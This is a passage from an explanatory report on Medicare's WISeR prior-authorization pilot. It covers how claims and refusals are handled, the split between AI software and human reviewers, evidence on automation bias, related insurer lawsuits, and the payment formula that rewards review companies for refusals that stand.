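After the injection, the practice puts the tracking number on its claim, which lets the claim skip the review of medical need. Medicare pays its part and the patient owes her usual 20%. CGS can still deny an approved claim for a technical billing reason, or because of new information that would have led to a refusal. An approved claim gets some protection from later audits, unless an auditor suspects fraud or notices unusual billing.

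If the number has not arrived, the practice should wait for it before billing. A claim without it may go to pre-payment review, which delays payment even though Innovaccer has already approved the injection.

### If Innovaccer refuses

If the practice forgot to attach the physical therapy notes and a reviewer finds no evidence that the patient tried simpler treatment, the letter must explain the refusal in detail. CMS has written standard reasons for the companies to use, each tied to a coverage condition. It also requires the companies to suggest suitable alternatives to a treatment they refuse.

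The practice's simplest response is to add the missing notes and resubmit. It can do this as many times as it likes, quoting the tracking number of the latest refusal. In Ohio, the doctor, facility, patient, date and billing codes must all match the original request, or Innovaccer will treat the resubmission as a new request. The company bears the cost of reviewing it again, according to the National Law Review, a legal news site, but the practice pays its own staff to prepare it while the patient waits in pain.

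If the disagreement is medical rather than about paperwork, the doctor can ask to speak to a reviewer. CMS calls this peer-to-peer review and offers it only as part of a resubmission. In Ohio, the practice requests it through Innovaccer's website, and the company then calls to arrange a time. The reviewer must have specialist expertise in the patient's condition, and the company must make a real effort to fit the doctor's schedule. A decision must follow within 24 hours of the conversation.

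The doctor might use the call to explain that the patient could not tolerate physical therapy, which is also a valid ground for coverage. Arguing that Medicare's four-week rule is too strict would be less likely to succeed, because the reviewer must give priority to the published coverage determinations and may use guidelines from medical societies only where something remains unclear.

### Going ahead after a refusal

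A refusal does not forbid the injection. The doctor can still give it, but someone other than Medicare will probably have to pay.

If Innovaccer refused because it judged the injection medically unnecessary, the doctor should first give the patient an Advance Beneficiary Notice of Non-coverage. This standard Medicare form gives the reason Medicare is likely to deny payment and an estimate of the cost. She can decline the injection, accept it and have the practice bill Medicare, or accept it without a Medicare claim. She keeps the right to appeal only if the practice bills Medicare. The practice may ask her to pay immediately.

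When the claim arrives, CGS denies it. Under CMS's guide, such a claim does not get another medical review. CMS's current instructions do not allow the contractor to approve it, although an early summary by the National Law Review suggested that it could. Leaving off the tracking number should not help either. CGS rejects a claim if the practice has a decision but omits the number, and in Washington, Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* warns that a claim following a refusal will be denied with or without it.

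If the notice was valid, the patient owes the full charge. If the practice gave no notice or a defective one, it generally can't bill her under Medicare's rules and absorbs the loss. If she has a second insurer, the practice can send the denied claim there. Medigap policies, which many people buy to cover their 20% share, generally won't pay because they follow Medicare's decisions. If she also has Medicaid, the refusal is enough to show the state that Medicare won't pay, although the practice may still need a formal denial before it can bill.

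For a procedure in a hospital, CGS also denies the claims for associated services, such as the doctor's fee, anesthesia and any implanted device. If it has already paid them, it can take the money back.

### Appealing

Nobody can appeal a refusal itself, because Medicare's ordinary appeals process deals with claims and no claim exists yet. Once CGS denies the claim, the doctor or the patient has 120 days to ask CGS to look at it again. If that fails, they can go to an independent contractor, then to an administrative law judge, then to the Medicare Appeals Council and finally to a federal court, although the judge and the court hear only cases above a minimum value. If an appeal succeeds, Medicare pays and the practice refunds whatever the patient paid beyond her normal share.

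The pilot preserves every existing right of appeal, but a patient can use that right only after she has had the treatment, and either she or her doctor must risk paying for it. Taking that risk may be possible for an injection but is much harder for an implant that costs tens of thousands of dollars. A patient who cannot take the risk depends on her doctor's willingness to keep resubmitting the request.

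### Treating first

If the doctor had not asked for approval, the patient could have had the injection that day. The practice would then have submitted a claim without a tracking number, and CGS would have held it for pre-payment review.

Innovaccer then sends a letter asking for the records, and the practice has 45 days from the date of the letter to supply them. For treatment in a hospital or surgery center, the letter goes to the facility rather than the doctor. Once Innovaccer has received all the records, it has three days to decide. It sends its decision to CGS, which pays or denies the claim. The practice gets no decision letter from Innovaccer. A practice that uses the full 45 days may wait nearly seven weeks for a decision within the official limits, but it can shorten the wait by replying quickly.

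CGS denies the claim if no records arrive in time, so a lost letter can cost the practice the whole payment. In August, Innovaccer reported "high volumes of returned mail" and said it no longer accepted medical records by mail. In November, CGS's main page for Ohio doctors, *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*, still gave a postal address for sending records to Innovaccer. CGS also warned there that Innovaccer could not match records to a claim if the practice used the wrong cover sheet. If CGS denies a claim because the records never arrived, the practice can appeal.

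The practice has already paid for the staff, drugs and imaging, and has to wait to be paid. If CGS denies the claim, the practice usually bears the loss, because a doctor who expected Medicare to pay had no reason to warn the patient that it might not. So the patient is often better protected from a bill on this route than if she goes ahead after a refusal.

A doctor cannot request prior authorization after giving the injection. A doctor who learns the next day that the service was on the list has to go through pre-payment review.

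### Is prior authorization optional?

CMS describes prior authorization under the pilot as voluntary, which is true of submitting the request. A doctor may treat first without penalty, and the same coverage rules apply either way. A doctor with good records may reasonably prefer to treat first and avoid the wait.

The review is mandatory because doctors cannot opt out of both routes, so CGS is wrong to tell them that the pilot is voluntary. The Ohio Hospital Association's *Ohio Included in New WISeR Medicare Prior Authorization Model for 17 Services* (2025) was more accurate, telling hospitals that they would have to take one route or the other. JD Supra's *Is AI WISeR?* noted that doctors who choose the later review bear the risk.

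Whether a provider can realistically skip prior authorization depends largely on the price of the service. A pain clinic can afford to lose payment for an occasional injection, but few surgery centers would implant an expensive nerve stimulator without knowing whether Medicare would pay. The patient has no say in which route the doctor takes.

The rules also give doctors some reason not to request prior authorization for a cheap procedure in a borderline case. If Innovaccer refuses a request, CGS automatically denies the claim, but if the doctor never made one, a reviewer must examine the patient's records before CGS can deny the claim on medical grounds.

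### The exemption for reliable doctors

CMS wants to exempt doctors who consistently follow the rules from both kinds of review. To qualify for this exemption, often called "gold carding", a doctor must submit at least 10 prior authorization requests within an assessment period of up to a year and have at least 90% of them approved. Requests for different services count together. A review company may lower the 90% threshold but not raise it. Only prior authorization requests count, so a doctor who always treats first can never qualify, which gives doctors another reason to use the voluntary route.

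An exemption lasts at least a year. Before it starts, CMS's anti-fraud center checks that the doctor is in good standing. During the exemption, the company can ask for records on at most 10 claims a year. If one of those claims does not meet the medical necessity requirement, the Medicare contractor takes back the payment. A doctor who loses the exemption gets at least 60 days' notice.

The exemption has begun in Washington but not in Ohio. National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) reported in June that the exemption would start in Washington on July 6, with the other states following quarter by quarter, and warned that many doctors would struggle to meet the 90% approval threshold. Virtix Health chose a lower threshold of 80%, according to its *July WISeR Updates* (2026). On June 1 it notified the doctors who met that threshold, and it planned its next assessment for October 1.

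In Ohio, Innovaccer has kept the 90% threshold and plans to exempt only individual doctors, not whole group practices. In August it was approving about 80% of cases, so a doctor with an average record would have qualified in Washington but not in Ohio. Innovaccer said in its August slides that exemptions would start in early 2027, and in November it still said on its website that it was preparing the program. The pain specialist in Columbus will therefore have to keep sending in records for at least the rest of 2026, however good the practice's record is.

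## What does the AI decide, and what does a human decide?

Under WISeR, software may approve a request with no human involved, but a licensed clinician must review every refusal. CMS's published rules do not say that this clinician must be a physician. A common but inaccurate account is that AI flags doubtful procedures and a doctor makes every final decision. For example, the trade publication Digital Health Insights wrote before the launch that licensed physicians would make the final coverage determinations.

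CMS set out this division in its 2025 request for applications. The agency wants software to handle as much of the work as it safely can, and says in its FAQ that it is aiming for "auto-approvals" wherever possible.

| Decision | Can software make it alone? | What CMS requires of a human |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a request | Yes | Nothing |
| Refuse a request | No | A clinician must confirm that the request does not meet Medicare's rules |
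| Approve part of a request | Only the approved part | A clinician must review the refused billing codes |
| Dismiss a request | CMS's instructions do not forbid it | No medical review |
| Treat a request as urgent | No | The company must consult a clinician |
| Judge a claim after treatment | No | A clinician must review the medical records |

It makes sense to treat approvals and refusals differently. If software wrongly approves an injection, Medicare pays for it, as it usually would have before 2026, but if software were allowed to refuse requests, a mistake might leave a patient without treatment that Medicare covers. A wrong approval can still lead to an unnecessary operation, which the pilot is meant to prevent, and a clinician at the company may never see the case.

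The rule also doesn't cover dismissals, which have been common in Ohio. Most should be harmless, since many involve services outside the pilot, but a mistaken dismissal delays a patient's treatment even though no clinician has looked at the records.

When a doctor treats a patient without requesting prior authorization, the claim is supposed to get more human review. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a clinician reviews every claim that goes to pre-payment review, including those the company approves.

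### Who reviews the refusals?

CMS describes the reviewers as "appropriately licensed" clinicians with expertise in the service. Its instructions to the companies use two job titles, "WISeR Clinician" and "WISeR Clinical Reviewer", and leave the definitions to each company's contract. "Clinician" can include nurses and physician assistants. CMS's public guidance does not require a physician for an ordinary refusal, though the contracts may set a stricter standard.

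That is similar to the federal rule for Medicare Advantage, under which a physician "or other appropriate health care professional" must review a refusal on medical grounds. CMS expects more of the reviewer when a doctor resubmits a request and asks to discuss it. For knee arthroscopy, for example, CMS suggested a board-certified orthopedic surgeon.

Virtix Health, the review company in Washington, promises more than CMS's public rules require. It says that a board-certified medical doctor with relevant expertise makes every decision to refuse. The doctor must be licensed in at least one US state, but not necessarily in Washington.

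CMS's *WISeR Provider Fact Sheet* says the companies employ the reviewers, and the companies earn money from refusals that stand. A doctor who receives a refusal may also find it hard to judge how carefully someone reviewed the request. CMS's list of what the refusal letter must contain does not include the reviewer's name or qualifications, or whether software recommended the refusal.

### How the software works

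Review companies receive medical records as a mix of scanned faxes, typed notes, test results and forms. The pain specialist in Columbus sent a request for a patient who has had leg pain from a slipped disc for two months. Prior authorization software typically handles such a request in four steps.

1. It converts scanned pages into text, a process called optical character recognition, and sorts them by type.
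2. It extracts the relevant facts, such as the diagnosis, when the pain began and which treatments the patient has tried. Older programs look for codes and keywords. Newer ones use language models, which can also interpret a free-text note such as "no relief after 6 wks PT".
3. It compares those facts with Medicare's coverage rule, broken down into a checklist. For each condition, the software marks the evidence as present, absent or unclear.
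4. It approves the request if the evidence satisfies every condition, and otherwise sends it to a person, often with a summary and links to the relevant pages.

Software can easily check some conditions, such as how many injections the patient has had in the past year. Checking whether her pain "greatly affects" her quality of life is harder, because doctors record that in many different ways.

Mistakes can happen at any step. The software may misread "6 weeks" as "8 weeks" on a blurred fax, or miss the physical therapy notes because they are on the last of 90 pages. A language model can also produce a detail that isn't in the record, an error known as hallucination. If the software misses a fact, a person should get the chance to find it, though this delays the decision. The software may also approve a request based on an invented fact, without anyone checking. An incomplete summary may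 lead a busy clinician to refuse a request that qualifies.

Each company also has to decide how certain the software must be before it approves a request. Requiring more certainty means fewer wrong approvals but more work for the clinicians and longer waits.

### What the companies have disclosed

The six companies have described their products mainly in marketing material. The table draws on TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model*, a set of company profiles. For Ohio, it also draws on slides that Innovaccer showed the state's doctors in August.

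| Company and state | What it has said about its software |
|---|---|
| Cohere Health, Texas | Its platform can automate up to 90% of requests. It prompts doctors about missing information and suggests other treatments. |
| Genzeon, New Jersey | Simple programs handle intake. AI summarizes records, compares them with guidelines and sorts cases by complexity. People oversee the results. |
| Humata Health, Oklahoma | Machine learning finds and organizes the relevant records. The company aims to handle 90% of requests without manual work. |
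| Innovaccer, Ohio | It uses "multiple AI tools", which it has adjusted to find specific information in patients' charts, and is looking for better text recognition. |
| Virtix Health, Washington | It specializes in retrieving records and checking billing codes. It has published little about its prior authorization technology. |
| Zyter, Arizona | Its software converts scanned documents into text and routes requests automatically. |

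These descriptions mostly concern products the companies sell to other customers, and the versions used for Medicare may differ. Some of the products were built to prepare requests rather than judge them. Innovaccer's main prior authorization product, Flow Auth, prepares and submits requests and drafts appeals when an insurer refuses. Humata's software also prepares requests for doctors to send to health plans. Reviewing requests is a different job, though experience in getting them approved may help.

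The 90% figures are the share of requests that software can process without manual work, so they don't show how often it reaches the right answer. They also come from commercial insurance and private Medicare plans, where the mix of services is different from WISeR's.

At least two companies say their software cannot deny requests. Jeremy Friese, Humata's founder, told HFMA, an association for healthcare finance managers, that the company's software only flags the cases it cannot clear. Virtix Health says in *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* that its AI can only approve. Innovaccer acknowledged in August that people could misinterpret its use of AI, and that it could better explain what it does and does not use AI for.

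AI can still play a part in refusals. All refusals come from the smaller group of requests that the software does not approve. The clinician reviewing one of these requests may see the software's summary, its list of missing evidence or even a suggested reason for refusing. None of the six companies' descriptions explains in detail what the reviewer sees.

### What remains unknown

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) sued in March 2026 for records about the pilot, including any tests of the software for accuracy, bias or hallucinations. It has since published many of the records it received, including the companies' contracts and the applications of 66 companies, among them the six that CMS chose. EFF's list of the released records does not mention any such tests.

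The companies' applications contain some answers about AI. CMS asked each applicant what data it had used to train its models, which algorithms it planned to use, and how it would check the software and manage possible harms. But the companies wrote their applications in the summer of 2025, before they had handled any requests under the pilot, so the answers show at best what they planned and what they had done for other payers.

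When EFF released about 1,000 pages of the records, it wrote that little was known about the AI systems the companies were using. If a company trained its software on past decisions by private insurers, the software may apply stricter standards than Medicare's. If the software works less well on handwritten notes or poor scans, patients of small practices may wait longer than patients of large hospitals. These problems may not exist, but outsiders need test results to rule them out.

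It would be especially helpful to know how often clinicians approve a request that the software did not clear. A very low rate could mean that the software is accurate or that clinicians rarely question it, and auditing a sample of requests could show which. In its request for applications, CMS listed approvals, refusals, decision times and reversals among the data it might collect, but not this rate.

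### How accurate is software of this kind?

CMS had limited evidence on accuracy when it designed the pilot. It cited a consulting firm's 2022 estimate that AI could automate 50% to 75% of the manual work in prior authorization. It also cited a 2025 survey of health insurers in 16 states, in which 92% were using, planning to use or planning to explore AI or machine learning. These figures explain why insurers were interested but don't measure whether the software made good decisions. The same is true of the Massachusetts insurer's 2022 report of fast automated decisions on hip and knee procedures.

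*Determining Prior Authorization Approval for Lumbar Stenosis Surgery With Machine Learning* (De Barros et al., 2023), the spine surgery study that CMS cited, measured how accurately a model could predict whether surgeons would recommend an operation for a narrowed lower spine. The model was trained on 400 short case descriptions that surgeons had reviewed and tested on another 100. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.96 at separating patients who should have surgery from those who should not. Individual doctors scored 0.84 on average.

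The result is impressive, but the task was narrower than a review company's. The model received the patient's symptoms and scan findings in orderly case descriptions, whereas a review company has to find them in a stack of records. The researchers also compared the model's answers with surgeons' opinions rather than Medicare's coverage rules.

Two 2024 studies came closer to the companies' task by testing whether language models could find the answers in medical records. In *Can GPT Improve the State of Prior Authorization via Guideline Based Automated Question Answering?*, Vatsal, Singh and Tafreshi had a model answer the questions a health plan would ask about a patient. Their best method scored 0.61 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed and mistaken answers. In *Advancing Healthcare Automation*, Pandey and colleagues split the work among several specialized AI agents. The best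 model, GPT-4, judged 86.2% of checklist items correctly and reached the right overall judgment in 95.6% of cases.

The models in both studies are now well out of date, and current ones would probably do considerably better. But neither study tested the pilot's procedures or any of the six companies' systems, and even a better model cannot review a page that the doctor's office forgot to send.

If software wrongly approved even 2% of 10,000 requests, 200 patients could have procedures that did not meet Medicare's rules. In Medicare's older hospital outpatient program, auditors agreed with 99.1% of the decisions they checked. The review companies should have to meet a similar standard for both software approvals and human refusals.

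### Is human review a real check?

The requirement for human review protects patients only if the reviewer is willing and able to disagree with the software. *CMS Launches WISeR Model to Curb Medicare Overuse* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, questioned whether people could meaningfully oversee AI when it handles a high volume of cases. The volume has been high in Ohio, where Innovaccer's cases came to around 600 per working day between May and August 11, more than the company had expected. CMS's review instructions do not set a minimum time per request.

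Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, affects experts too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

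Explaining an AI's advice may not stop clinicians from following it when it is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians on descriptions of patients with breathing failure. On their own, the clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points, and showing them which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly improve it.

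Both experiments concerned diagnosis, so the results may not carry over fully to prior authorization. A reviewer who has to confirm that physical therapy notes are missing can look for them, and the patient's doctor can object if they were there. But AI may shape what the reviewer sees. Cohere, for example, sells health plans a tool called Review Assist. HIT Consultant, a health technology news site, says the tool reduces the time reviewers take and the errors they make, though it is describing health plans in general, not Cohere's work in Texas. Such a tool could improve reviews by helping a clinician find the right page, or weaken them if the clinician stops reading the rest of the record.

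There is weak evidence that reviewers in Texas disagree with the software. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) cites a Washington Post analysis, also cited in EFF's lawsuit, that found an approval rate of 62% at first and 84% after human review. If the first figure counts only approvals by software, people approved more than half of the requests that the software had not cleared. But doctors may also have sent in missing records between the two counts. *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the 62% as the AI's own decisions and refers to requests that the AI denied. If that were literally true, the company would have broken CMS's rule.

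### The lawsuits over Medicare Advantage

Critics' best evidence that human review can become a formality comes from private insurance. In November 2023, families of patients in Medicare Advantage sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving the hospital. They allege the company used the algorithm's predictions to cut off payment for nursing home care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only to guide care, not to make coverage decisions.

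The lawsuit, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, is the source of a widely repeated claim that the algorithm had a 90% error rate. The families say that 90% of appealed denials were reversed. Very few patients appeal, and those who do may have unusually strong cases, so the figure cannot show how often the algorithm was wrong overall. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let the families pursue those based on their contract. The plan's documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Another group of patients has sued Humana over the same algorithm.

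Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in the health news site STAT in 2023 that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told employees to keep the length of patients' stays within 1% of an algorithm's prediction. An employee with such a target has little freedom to disagree with the algorithm, no matter who officially makes the decision.

Fast reviews can have the same effect. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to read a medical record. Cigna replied that its system simply matched codes, did not use AI, and sped up payment for routine tests.

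WISeR differs from these cases. The algorithm in the UnitedHealth case predicts what a patient will need from what happened to similar patients, and a doctor cannot easily check such a prediction. Under WISeR, the companies are supposed to compare a patient's records with published criteria and must explain each refusal in those terms. But the cases show that it matters how much time reviewers have and what their managers reward, and CMS's published rules for WISeR barely address either.

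### CMS's reply

CMS tells its critics that technology alone cannot refuse coverage and that a person must make that decision. It says it audits the companies' decisions against Medicare's coverage rules, reduces payments to companies that make too many mistakes, and can remove companies with frequent errors from the pilot. It also points to the right to resubmit requests and appeal denied claims.

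Human review of refusals also matches current practice elsewhere. The *AI Position Paper* from NAIRO, a trade association for organizations that review insurers' decisions, describes WISeR as applying the same principle as the insurers' June 2025 pledge.

The audits are the most convincing part of CMS's reply, because they can catch a bad decision by the software, the reviewer or both. They would be more convincing if CMS published the results for each company and reported software approvals separately. Resubmissions and appeals are a weaker protection, since they depend on a doctor's office having time to pursue them.

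### Do state laws apply?

Several states have passed laws against using AI alone to deny care. Crowell & Moring lists Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Nevada among the states with new laws, and California and Illinois among those with older ones. Maryland and Nebraska prohibit insurers from denying, delaying or changing care solely because of an algorithm's output.

These laws probably do not bind WISeR. They are written for insurers and health plans, which states regulate, while Original Medicare is a federal program. Under the Constitution, a state generally cannot regulate federal operations unless Congress allows it. A review company carrying out CMS's instructions would have a strong argument that this protection covers its work too.

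It is not completely settled whether state AI laws apply to the review companies, because they are private businesses and CMS asked them in their applications how they would comply with state as well as federal regulations. The waivers in CMS's official notice do not settle this, since they concern federal provisions on prior authorization. Mondaq's *Coming January 2026 CMS Launches AI Program to Screen Prior Authorization Requests*, a legal commentary, warned of possible tension with state AI laws, but its example was from California, which is not in the pilot.

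Arizona, one of the pilot states, has stricter review rules than CMS. According to Crowell & Moring, its law requires clinical staff to review each denial individually and medical directors to reach their own conclusions rather than simply adopt someone else's advice. CMS requires a clinician to confirm that a request fails Medicare's rules, but its public guidance does not specify how independent that judgment must be. If Arizona's law applied to the pilot, a reviewer at Zyter could not simply accept the software's conclusion.

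## How are the companies paid, and does the pay reward refusals?

A review company earns nothing for approving a request. If it refuses one and the refusal stands, CMS pays it up to a quarter of what Medicare would typically have spent on the treatment. The company also earns a share when it reviews a claim after treatment and Medicare denies payment as a result.

CMS described this arrangement in its 2025 request for applications but did not give the percentage. It revised the payment rules on December 23, 2025, nine days before the pilot began. In March 2026, EFF put the companies' share of the savings at "as much as 20 percent," but the current terms, in the May 2026 version of CMS's guide for the companies, set it at 25%.

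### The formula for a refusal

When a company refuses a request before treatment, CMS multiplies four numbers:

Payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality multiplier

| Term | What it means | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Regional benchmark | Medicare's average spending on a visit at which a patient receives the service, without the patient's own share | Differs by service and area; CMS recalculates it every quarter |
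| Discount | The share of 2025 claims for the service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary | Differs by service and state; CMS gave 3% as an example in 2025 |
| Payment rate | The company's share of the savings | 25% for every service and state |
| Quality multiplier | An adjustment for the company's quality score that quarter | 100%, 95% or 90% |

To set the benchmark for epidural injections in Ohio, for example, CMS takes the claims Medicare paid there over the previous 12 months and updates them to current prices. It adds other services that doctors and hospitals billed with the injection on the same day, then takes the average. A refusal therefore also earns the company a share of the average cost of those related services.

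The discount accounts for money Medicare would have saved without the pilot. If its regular contractors were already denying 3% of claims for a service, CMS takes 3% off the benchmark. The discount should be small where those contractors rarely checked medical records.

CMS acknowledges that it cannot know what a doctor would have billed for a treatment that never took place. The formula also leaves out what Medicare spends on other care the patient receives instead. In KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026), Dorota Gribbin, a New Jersey doctor, described a patient who went to the hospital for more expensive care before the approval for a back procedure arrived. A refusal could have the same result as that delay, and the company would still receive its full share of the calculated savings.

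### Two examples in dollars

According to KFF, Medicare paid an average of $17,200 in 2024 for a visit at which a patient received one of the stimulators then on the pilot's list. KFF totals the costs of a visit much as CMS does, so its national figure can stand in for a regional benchmark. The example of the injection in Columbus assumes a benchmark of $300. Both examples use CMS's illustrative 3% discount.

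| Step | Epidural injection | Implanted stimulator |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | $300 | $17,200 |
| After the 3% discount | $291 | $16,684 |
| Company's 25% share, with a good quality score | $73 | $4,171 |
| The same share with a middling score (95%) | $69 | $3,962 |
| The same share with a poor score (90%) | $65 | $3,754 |

If the patient did not qualify for the stimulator, the refusal saves Medicare about $13,000 (the $17,200 it would have spent minus the $4,171 it pays the company), less the cost of any other treatment. The patient avoids an unnecessary operation and their share of the bill.

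Refusing a skin substitute would now earn a company roughly $500. At the 2024 average of $21,200 per visit, it would have earned about $5,100, but the benchmark uses current prices, which fell by about 90% in January 2026. After a major change in payment policy, CMS can also limit a benchmark to claims dated after the change, until it has a full year of them.

### Claims reviewed after treatment

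If a doctor treats the patient first and the company reviews the claim afterward, CMS bases the payment on the actual claim instead of a regional average. It adds up what Medicare would have paid, leaving out the patient's share, and subtracts any items on the claim that Medicare still pays for. It then applies the same discount, 25% rate and quality multiplier.

Suppose a hospital's claim for a stimulator would have cost Medicare $18,000, including $800 for a separate service that Medicare still covers. The averted spending is $17,200, and the company earns $4,171, the same amount it would earn for refusing the request in advance.

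A wrong decision at this stage usually costs the doctor or hospital money rather than depriving the patient of care. The guide does not make clear whether a company also earns a share when Medicare denies a claim because the records never arrived. CMS's shorter explanation of the pay says a claim must have failed Medicare's coverage criteria for the company to earn a share, which suggests that missing records alone should not qualify. The question matters in Ohio, where Innovaccer has reported large amounts of returned mail.

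### Which refusals earn money?

A company earns money on a refusal only if the refusal stands. CMS pays nothing for a refusal if the doctor resubmits within 120 days and the company then approves the request, or if Medicare pays the claim after an appeal. CMS also pays nothing for dismissals or for refusals of requests from doctors who are exempt from review. When a company approves part of a request, it can still earn money on the part it refuses.

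The guide's payment conditions do not exclude refusals for technical errors. A company could therefore earn money by refusing a request with a missing document if the doctor never sends the document, even though the patient may have qualified for the treatment.

CMS says that a company receives only one payment per patient for a given service, no matter how often the doctor resubmits the request. But the guide's detailed rules apply this limit only to requests from the same doctor or facility within 120 days. A company can therefore earn a second payment by refusing the service again when the patient sees another doctor, or when the first doctor submits a new request after the 120 days.

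Under the guide's wording, a company could also keep its payment for refusing one doctor's request even if it later approved a request from another doctor for the same treatment for the same patient. The refusal would then have saved Medicare nothing, though CMS may handle such cases differently in practice.

### When does the money arrive?

CMS settles the companies' pay by quarter, waiting at least 120 days after each quarter ends so that doctors have time to resubmit. The last possible day for a resubmission was July 28 for refusals from January to March 2026, and is January 27, 2027 for those from July to September. CMS had originally planned to hold payments for up to a year when a doctor resubmitted a request.

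CMS can also advance a company half of its expected earnings, usually within two months of the end of the quarter. CMS does not adjust the advance for the quality score, and some of the refusals it is based on may later become approvals. CMS subtracts the advance from the final payment and recovers any excess.

Appeals can take much longer. If a doctor or patient wins one after CMS has paid the company, CMS deducts the money from a later payment or bills the company for it. CMS can recover money this way from several quarters back.

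If a refusal is later reversed, the company must return the payment it received for that refusal, but it is not fined. It would not have received that money if it had approved the request, so its only loss is the cost of the extra work.

### A borderline request

Suppose the software cannot approve a request, and a clinician finds that the evidence barely meets or barely misses Medicare's coverage criteria. The company earns nothing by approving the request, but approval usually ends its work on it. Refusing may earn the company a payment, but if the doctor resubmits, the company must review the request again at its own expense.

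To see how this affects the choice, suppose that some doctors give up after a refusal, the rest resubmit once and succeed, and each extra review costs the company $100, including the clinician's time. The $100 is a guess, but the comparison between a cheap service and an expensive one does not depend much on the exact figure.

| Share of doctors who give up | Average result of refusing an injection | Average result of refusing a stimulator |
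|---|---|---|
| 5% | $91 loss | $114 gain |
| 30% | $48 loss | $1,181 gain |
| 60% | $4 gain | $2,463 gain |

Refusing the injection pays a company more than approving it only if about 58% or more of the doctors give up. For the stimulator, the threshold is a little over 2%, and it rises only to 2.6% with the lowest quality multiplier.

CMS argues that careless refusals cost the companies money. This is reasonable for cheap procedures, where one resubmission can cost more than the refusal would earn. The argument is much weaker for expensive implants, where one successful refusal can earn enough to cover the cost of many failed ones.

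The calculation leaves out factors that could change the result. Some resubmissions also fail, which makes refusing more profitable. Others lead to a call between the patient's doctor and a specialist reviewer, which may cost the company well over $100. A pattern of reversals could also draw CMS's attention.

The companies also have to pay for handling the requests they approve, and a company that approved every request would have no income from the pilot. If handling an injection request costs $20 on average and a refusal earns $73, a company that reviewed only injections would need more than 27% of requests to end in refusals that stand to cover its costs. In practice, income from refusing expensive services can cover the cost of handling other requests.

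The companies earn nothing from an approval, so they also have a good reason to keep its cost down by approving clear cases quickly and automatically, as CMS wants.

### How much do mistakes cost a company?

CMS gives each company a quality score every quarter, based partly on timeliness and on audits of whether its decisions followed Medicare's coverage rules. In its 2025 request for applications, CMS also planned to include surveys asking doctors and patients how easy it was to submit requests and how clearly the company explained its decisions.

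| Share of available quality points | Share of pay the company keeps |
|---|---|
| 85% to 100% | 100% |
| 60% to 84% | 95% |
| Below 60% | 90% |

A company can miss 15% of the points without losing any pay, and one that earned no points would still keep 90% of its pay under the formula. In an article for EFF, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) drew attention to how small these cuts are.

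Suppose a company would earn $1 million in a quarter with a good score. A score in the lowest band would cost it $100,000. At the reduced rate, it could make up the loss with 27 more stimulator refusals that stood. A company that fell from the top band to the bottom one would need about 11% more income from refusals to earn the same amount.

A single wrong refusal has even less effect, because it reduces the company's pay through the quality score only if it helps push that score into a lower band. The score combines several measures, so a company may also offset some inaccurate decisions with good results on other measures.

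The quality multiplier is therefore a weak deterrent to inaccurate refusals. It is still useful because it applies to all of a company's earnings for the quarter, including those from correct refusals. But CMS would deter inaccurate refusals more strongly if it cut pay more steeply for them or charged a penalty for each one its auditors found.

CMS can also require a corrective plan from a company, withhold its pay or remove it from the pilot. Removal could cost a company years of income and damage its reputation with other customers, so the prospect might restrain a company that would be willing to accept a 10% cut.

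CMS has threatened to withhold pay at least once. In February 2026, it warned Innovaccer that it would do so if the company missed deadlines for fixing problems, including a late website, according to Hanson's Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*. In March, CMS also questioned "denial patterns" at Virtix Health. These letters show that the agency was watching the companies, but it threatened Innovaccer over poor service rather than wrong refusals. CMS may also be reluctant to remove a company because it would then have to find another to review requests in that state.

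### What if the patient gives up?

CMS argues that paying only once encourages companies to make the right decision the first time. That works if the doctor is likely to challenge a mistake. If the doctor has no time to resubmit, or the patient decides to live with the pain, the mistaken refusal stands and the company earns as much as it would for a correct one.

The companies therefore have the most financial reason to refuse treatment when the doctor is unlikely to contest the refusal. Whether a doctor contests it has little to do with how much the patient needs the treatment. A large hospital may have staff who handle refusals full time, while a small practice may have one person who does it alongside other work.

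Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, lives two and a half hours from the clinic where he gets spinal injections. He told KFF Health News that the new approval requirement forced him to make an extra trip. When the clinic asked him to come back to fill out a form about how he felt, he did not go. Curry had received his latest injection, so he was not giving up after a refusal, but his case shows that a seemingly small demand can put a patient off.

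Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, told KFF Health News that prior authorization saves insurers money partly because of the waiting and inconvenience it causes. She questioned whether it simply shifts costs to patients and doctors. Under WISeR, the government also bears some of the cost, because Medicare pays its regular contractors to handle appeals. Abe Sutton of the Innovation Center said CMS had accounted for the potential cost of additional appeals.

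A doctor may also give up on a refused request because the refusal was right. The patient may never have tried simpler treatment, or the scan may not show what the coverage rule requires. CMS wants such refusals to stand. EFF reported that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. To learn how many of those refusals were correct, auditors would have to check the medical records, including those of patients whose doctors never resubmitted, rather than count the refusals that went unchallenged.

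### Is this a bounty on denials?

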